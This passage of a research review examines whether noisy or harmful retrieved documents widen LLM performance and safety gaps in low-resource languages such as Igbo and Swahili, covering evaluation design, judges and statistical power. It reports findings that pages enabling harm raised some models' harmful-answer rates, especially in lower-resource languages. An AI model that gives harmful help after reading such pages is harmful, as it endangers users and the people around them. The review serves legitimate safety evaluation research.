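When the closed models answered in the page's language, harm clearly rose in Chinese and Hindi, but the changes in Igbo and Swahili could be due to chance. The higher-resource languages did worse here, the opposite of what we would expect if the risks from retrieval and low-resource languages compounded.

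The averages depend heavily on a few models. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers fell by 21.7 points in Swahili. With GPT-4.1 excluded, the closed models' average increase in Igbo and Swahili is 9.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the mid-sized models, most of the increase in Chinese and Hindi came from Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese. The small models' average rate fell in Igbo and Swahili, but with Qwen-2.5-3B excluded, it hardly changed.

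When the closed models had to answer English requests in Swahili, refusals rose from 30.6% to 48.3% of answers. Refusals also rose in Igbo, from 31.3% to 38.6%, but fell in Chinese, from 35.6% to 27.8%, and in Hindi, from 36.6% to 26.6%. So a closed model can refuse in Swahili when the request is in English, and may even do so more often than when it answers in English. This suggests that the main weakness is in how models respond to the request, not in the language they write in.

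None of these experiments combined a Swahili request with a Swahili page, as would happen when a Swahili speaker searches a Swahili collection. Nawal and colleagues changed the language of either the request or the page, but not both, to separate their effects. Changing both could have a larger or smaller effect than the separate results suggest.

### Whether harmful pages widen the gap

Every page in the multilingual study came from the most harmful of the five categories in the earlier English study. The multilingual study has no results for clean pages, so it cannot show whether a dangerous page adds more harm in Igbo than in English.

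The rise from 9% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be almost entirely a baseline gap. The dangerous page added little if the model would also have helped with many of these Igbo requests after reading a harmless page or no page. A large baseline gap is likely, because *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found weak refusals without retrieval. But the English experiments show that pages can weaken refusals further, and nobody knows whether this effect is larger when refusals are already weak, or smaller because the model already helps with many of the requests.

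Repeating the experiment with neutral and off-topic pages would do much to settle this. The English study already has pages of both kinds, and the multilingual study has a method for translating them. The researchers would again need the audit to separate refusals from failures to understand. Native speakers have so far checked the harm ratings only in English, Chinese and Hindi, so they would also need to check those in Igbo and Swahili.

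Another limit is that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are older than the leading models of December 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to what a user would get today. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its newer Opus 5 gave a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Overall rates can hide a worse rate in one language. For example, a model that gave harmful replies to 1% of requests in six languages and 15% in Igbo would have an overall rate of 3% if each language had the same number of requests.

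## Whether the studies measure the same gap

Most of the studies described so far lack at least one of the four scores needed to calculate widening. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) includes all four for a fact-checking task. The table compares it with seven earlier studies.

| Study | Languages | Basis for "low-resource" | Noise | Questions | Score | Models | Clean condition | Low-resource result | Can show widening |
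|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing When You Don't Know* | 18 | Small Wikipedia | Search results without the answer | Native, different in each language | "Yes" or "I don't know" | 11 | No | Fewer false "yes" replies, more missed answers | No |
| Qi and colleagues, Global-MMLU | 42 | None given | Three distractors | Translated | Letter of the right option | 4 small open | Yes | Much lower when clean, similar loss | Yes |
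| *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* | 10 | Joshi classes | One false document | Translated | Match with answer key, judged by a model | 6 | Partly | Similar loss on facts, perhaps larger on reasoning | With assumptions |
| Ki and colleagues | 6 | Only Bengali has the label | False statement in one of two articles | Same in English and one other language | Share of true answers | 8 | Yes | Bengali close to the others | For Bengali only |
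| Suzgun and colleagues | 6 | None given | Whatever the web search returned | Native, different in each language | Multiple choice | 6 chatbots | No | Hindi lower | No |
| Nawal and colleagues | 7 | Size in a web collection | Page that enables harm | Translated | Harm, judged by a model | 10 | No | More pages opened, harm up or down depending on the model | No |
| Chirkova and colleagues | 13 | None given | Ordinary search results | One translated set, one native | Shared three-character sequences | 4 | No | Depends on the question set | No |
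| Shah | 4 | Assumed order | Deleted, replaced or altered sentences | Native, different in each language | Share of right verdicts | 2 small open | Yes | Much lower when clean, smaller loss | Roughly |

Only Qi and colleagues report scores with both clean and noisy documents for the same questions in many low-resource languages. The other studies in the table are narrower, and some measure only a baseline gap.

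### A recent study with all four scores

Shah took 190 claims each in English, German, Greek and Romanian from a fact-checking collection. For each claim, Shah gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the fact-checkers' article, after another model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. To add noise, Shah deleted sentences, replaced them with random ones in the same language, or, most damagingly, altered details in the sentences closest to the claim.

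The scores for the harshest alterations show the opposite of Shah's conclusion that losses grow as a language's resources shrink. Llama's English accuracy fell from 80.00% to 16.84%, a loss of 63 points. Its Romanian accuracy was only 17.89% with the clean article, so it could not lose more than 18 points. The gap between the two languages was 62 points before the alterations and at most 17 after them. German lost 46 points, and its loss was smaller than that of English on all three of the scales compared earlier (points, share of the clean score and log-odds).

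This is weak evidence that noise harms Romanian less, because the scoring treats caution as error. Nearly all the claims are false, so the expected verdict is nearly always "Refuted". Once half the evidence is gone, "Not Enough Evidence" may be the sensible verdict, but it counts as a mistake. Llama's low Romanian score could come from often answering "Not Enough Evidence" in that language.

It is also unclear which claims the percentages cover. Shah says that accuracy covers only the refuted claims, of which there are 109 in German. But Llama's German score of 70.53% corresponds to 134 out of 190 claims, so it must also include replies to the other 81.

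### Which languages count as low-resource

The studies are inconsistent about which languages they call low-resource. Romanian is one of Shah's two low-resource languages, but in the Global-MMLU results it ranks 13th of 42 by number of questions with a gold passage, which puts it in the top third with English and German. The labels for Hindi and Bengali are just as inconsistent.

Moving a single language between the high- and low-resource groups can reverse the result. On Global-MMLU, noise widens Qwen2.5-7B's gap by 0.74 points, but this depends on the model's large loss in Bengali. If Bengali moves to the high-resource group, noise appears to narrow the gap by 0.2 points.

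The safety results depend less on how the languages are grouped. The closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested opened pages 31.8 points more often in the four lower-resource languages than in English. Adding Hindi to that group lowers the difference to 26.3 points, which is still large.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* recommends that researchers say which resource a language lacks. That would help here because different shortages would cause different failures. A small Wikipedia makes it harder to find a gold passage, while a lack of training text makes it harder for the model to read one. Romanian may have enough of both for a large model but too little training text for Llama 3.1 8B.

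### How answers are scored

A name written in another alphabet can have several correct spellings. Chirkova and colleagues give the example of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. If the answer key has "sofya kovalevskaya" and the model writes "sofia kovalevskaia", a metric that matches whole words scores the reply zero. A metric that matches three-character sequences scores it 69.2%, because the reply contains nine of the 13 sequences in the answer key.

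This metric is still stricter in some languages than in others. In MKQA, the median answer has 11 characters in English but 6 in Korean and Chinese. A three-character Korean name contains only one three-character sequence, so one spelling difference reduces the score to zero.

Spelling problems create a baseline gap between the languages and also distort the measured effect of noise on that gap. Suppose that noise lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 70% in both English and Swahili, and that the metric recognizes 95% of correct answers in English but only 70% in Swahili. The measured scores then fall from 76% to 66.5% in English and from 56% to 49% in Swahili. This produces a false baseline gap of 20 points that narrows by 2.5 points under noise, so noise seems to do less harm in Swahili.

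The error reverses if noise changes how the model spells. English distractors may lead it to write a name the English way. If the metric then recognizes only 60% of correct Swahili answers under noise, the noisy Swahili score is 42% and the measured gap widens by 4.5 points. Neither result measures how well the model handles distractors.

Multiple choice avoids the spelling problem but shrinks every difference. A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among m options scores

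k + (1 − k) / m

so any gap or noise penalty appears smaller by a factor of 1 − 1/m. With the four options of Global-MMLU, a true widening of 4 points would show up as 3. This assumes that the model does guess when it doesn't know, which some of the weaker models failed to do.

Answer options help chatbots in other ways besides letting them guess. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the five options in their one-day trial, the chatbots' score fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three models graded the replies. If guessing were the only difference, the score without options would have been about 84%. A chatbot can also use the options to work out what kind of detail the question requires and, sometimes, to recognize that it has found the wrong article.

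The loss without the options ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, so the options helped weaker systems more. If they also help more in languages the models handle less well, the Hindi gap of roughly 10 points is an underestimate. This is a guess, because Suzgun and colleagues report the trial's results by model but not by language.

### Who judges the answers

Free-text answers need to be scored, usually by another language model. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate harm on a five-point scale. For each of English, Chinese and Hindi, one graduate student who was a native speaker also rated 400 replies without knowing which model had written them. The student and GPT-4o gave the same score to 85% of the English replies, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi.

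The decline in agreement may not mean that GPT-4o is a worse judge in languages with fewer resources. Two raters agree more often by chance when most replies fall into one category. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.72 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.73 in Hindi. By that measure, GPT-4o did about equally well in all three languages.

No native speaker rated the replies in the four lower-resource languages. Nawal and colleagues translated these replies into English and had the translations judged again. The original and its translation received the same label (harmful or not) for 72.4% to 94.7% of replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 72.7% to 86.4%. These checks would catch random errors, but not errors that both models make in the same way, such as a shared misreading of Igbo.

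Judge errors can be put in a formula. If a judge flags a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

measured harm rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and any difference between two conditions shrinks by a factor of s − f. Suppose a dangerous page raises the true rate by 20 points in both languages. A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 in English reports a rise of 16 points. If it catches only 70% of harmful replies in Igbo, with the same f, it reports a rise of 12. The measured widening is −4 points although the true one is zero.

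In Shah's study, two models scored how well each reply reasoned from its evidence, and Shah rated 60 of the replies by hand, 15 per language. The models' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than with Shah's (0.82 and 0.88). For the most heavily altered articles, both models rated the English replies above the German ones, while Shah rated the German ones higher. Fifteen replies per language are too few to tell which ranking is right, but the disagreement shows that a ranking of languages can depend on the rater.

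A model being tested can also write the questions or grade the answers. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* used Gemini-2.5-Flash to decide whether answers were correct, including Gemini's own. Suzgun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write their news questions, and it then scored highest. However, every chatbot answered the same questions, and Gemini's lead of under one point was too small to matter.

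### Translated questions and native questions

Researchers can write new questions in each language or translate one set into all of them. New questions reflect what speakers of each language ask, but a lower score in Hindi, for example, may then mean only that the Hindi questions were harder. Translation keeps the questions the same across languages, but they still reflect the interests of the people who originally asked them.

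Chirkova and colleagues tested the same model, Command-R-35B, on MKQA, which consists of questions translated from English, and on XOR-TyDi QA, which has questions written by native speakers. The table gives the difference in points between each language's score and the English score when the system searched the Wikipedia in the language of the question.

| Language | Translated questions (MKQA) | Native questions (XOR-TyDi QA) |
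|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 33.9 | −1.3 |
| Finnish | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Japanese | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| Korean | 38.7 | 23.4 |
| Russian | 19.2 | 1.9 |

With native questions, the Arabic gap disappears and the Russian one nearly does. The English score in the last column comes from a different set of English questions, which may have been harder, so the comparison isn't perfect. But for all five languages, the best collection to search also changes, from the English Wikipedia for translated questions to the local one for native questions.

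A researcher who translates English questions and runs a live search unintentionally gives the low-resource group more noise. For example, Arabic Wikipedia may not cover an American television series, so an Arabic search for a question about it returns distractors. Using a fixed set of documents for each question removes this problem.

Translation can also damage a question in ways that are hard to see in the results. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), whose benchmark *XHotpotQA* contains translated questions in 24 languages, point out that the question and the document may spell a name differently, and that translation can simplify or distort the relations between words. A simplified distractor might be easier to reject than the original, and a garbled gold passage would lower the score on clean documents, leaving less room for it to fall when noise is added.

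Shah's study shows that a gap is hard to interpret when the questions differ. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised Llama's clean score from 17.89% to 50.53%, still well short of its 80.00% on the English claims. Shah attributes the remaining gap partly to context lost in translation, but the Romanian claims may equally have been harder to check.

### Averages that hide opposite results

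Across the ten models in the study by Nawal and colleagues, the average rate of harmful answers after a model opened a page was 55.5% in English and 57.9% in the lower-resource languages. Hardly any of the models had a gap close to that 2.4-point average. The rate was lower than in English for the small models and higher for the mid-sized and closed ones.

Averages over languages can mislead in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the linked page for 39.5% of harmful requests in English. Its average across the four lower-resource languages was 73%, but the rate was 44.7% in Swahili, 48.0% in Igbo, and 100% in both Lao and Haitian Creole. The average therefore overstates the problem for Swahili speakers and understates it for Lao speakers.

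The distractor results show a similar spread within the low-resource group. On Global-MMLU, Aya-Expanse-8B's changes ranged from a gain of 0.3 points in Shona to a loss of 14.2 in Telugu.

### How many questions it takes

Even a well-designed study can miss a widening gap if it has too few questions. An experiment's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. An experiment with less power will often find no significant difference, which readers may mistake for evidence that there is none.

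Take the invented scores from earlier, 80% and 70% in high-resource languages and 60% and 50% in low-resource ones, with n different questions behind each score. The widening combines all four scores, so their sampling errors add up:

Standard error = √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n] = √(0.86 / n)

With 250 questions per score, the standard error is 5.9 points. To give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the true widening must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), or about 16 points. Detecting a widening of 5 points with the same reliability would require about 2,700 questions per score.

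In most cases, distractors have changed multiple-choice accuracy by less than 5 points in total. If noise lowered accuracy by 10 points for English speakers, it would have to lower it by 26 points for Swahili speakers to widen the gap between them by 16.

Using the same questions throughout greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that the model gets right or wrong whatever the documents cancel out when each question is compared with itself, so the number needed depends on how many answers change. Suppose that in each language noise turns 12 of every 100 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 points. The table assumes that if noise makes the model get a question wrong in English, it is somewhat more likely to do so in Swahili, with a correlation of 0.3 between the changes.

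| Design | Smallest detectable widening with 250 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions behind all four scores | 16.4 points | 2,700 |
| Same questions clean and noisy, different ones in each language | 9.0 points | 820 |
| Same questions in every condition and language | 7.6 points | 570 |

Most of the saving comes from using the same questions with clean and noisy documents. Using the same questions across languages saves less under these assumptions, but it also removes the worry that one language had harder questions. Asking each question several times can add some precision, because a model's answers vary. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

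A benchmark's total size can be misleading when its items are split across many languages. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests routing decisions in 12 languages, has 322 test items but only about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the items in one language, their scores must differ by 34 points for the benchmark to detect the difference reliably at a strict 1% significance level. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

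The number of languages also limits what the studies can show. Qi and colleagues used 4,136 questions per language, which is plenty to compare English with Telugu. But generalizing to low-resource languages means treating the tested languages as a sample, and Aya's losses varied widely within each group of 14 languages. Its gap narrowed by 0.21 points, but the 95% confidence interval for languages like these runs from a narrowing of about 2.6 points to a widening of about 2.1. With this much variation, reliably detecting a 2-point widening would take about 35 languages per group, however many questions each language had.

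### A study that could settle the question

Three benchmarks from 2026 have parts of the right design. *XHotpotQA* supplies distractors with all 7,405 of its validation questions. But each question appears in only one language, which leaves about 309 per language, and each passage is in a randomly chosen language. Its models also answered from the supporting sentences alone, and the distractors were used only in a separate selection step. Its archive does hold 375,864 parallel versions of the training questions, 24 for each of the 15,661 originals, which could be used to compare languages on the same questions.

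*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) adds distractors one by one between two documents that a model must combine, and reports scores by the language of the question. On-topic distractors lowered scores more than irrelevant ones did. The test covers only cases where the model's reasoning had already looked unfaithful to the documents, and such cases may be more common in some languages than in others.

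*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tests mathematics without retrieval, but it shows that a paired design can detect a widening gap between high- and low-resource languages. It changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and compares scores on the changed problems with scores on the originals. With every model, low-resource languages lost a larger share of their score than high-resource ones. Part of this difference could come from measuring losses as shares, because the same drop is a larger share of a lower score. In Twi, the median drop was 12.1 for open models and 13.5 for closed ones.

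A decisive study of retrieval would use questions written by native speakers of several languages, not only English, and have people translate each question into all the other languages. The facts should be invented or newer than the models, so that the models can't answer from memory. Each question would come with five sets of documents: the gold passage alone; the gold passage with unrelated text; the gold passage with distractors; the gold passage with a passage that contradicts it; and distractors alone. The sets should be complete in every language, not cut to a fixed number of tokens as in NoMIRACL.

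Matching the difficulty of the distractors across languages is the hardest part of the comparison. The distracting effect defined by Amiraz and colleagues is unsuitable for this because it scores each passage by how often it misleads a particular model. If researchers chose Swahili distractors that misled the model as often as the English ones, they would remove the difference they were looking for. They could instead translate the same distractors and ask native speakers how plausible each one seems. A second set, retrieved from each language's own Wikipedia, would show how much easier or harder real search results are.

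Raters would label each reply as correct, wrong, an abstention, a refusal or a failure, such as an unreadable answer or one in the wrong language. A correct answer in English to a Swahili question needs its own label because researchers disagree about whether to accept it. The raters should be native speakers who don't know which documents the model received. With 600 questions, ten languages and five sets of documents, each model would produce 30,000 replies. Rating one reply a minute would take 500 hours and cost $9,250 at the $18.50 an hour that the NoMIRACL annotators earned. A cheaper option is to have a model label every reply and people check a few hundred per language, enough to estimate s and f and correct the totals.

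A safety version would use the neutral and off-topic pages suggested earlier, add harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, and put both the requests and the pages in Swahili. With the 296 requests that Nawal and colleagues used, it could detect only a large effect. If changing the page altered a fifth of one model's replies in each language, the smallest detectable increase in the gap between languages would be about 10 percentage points.
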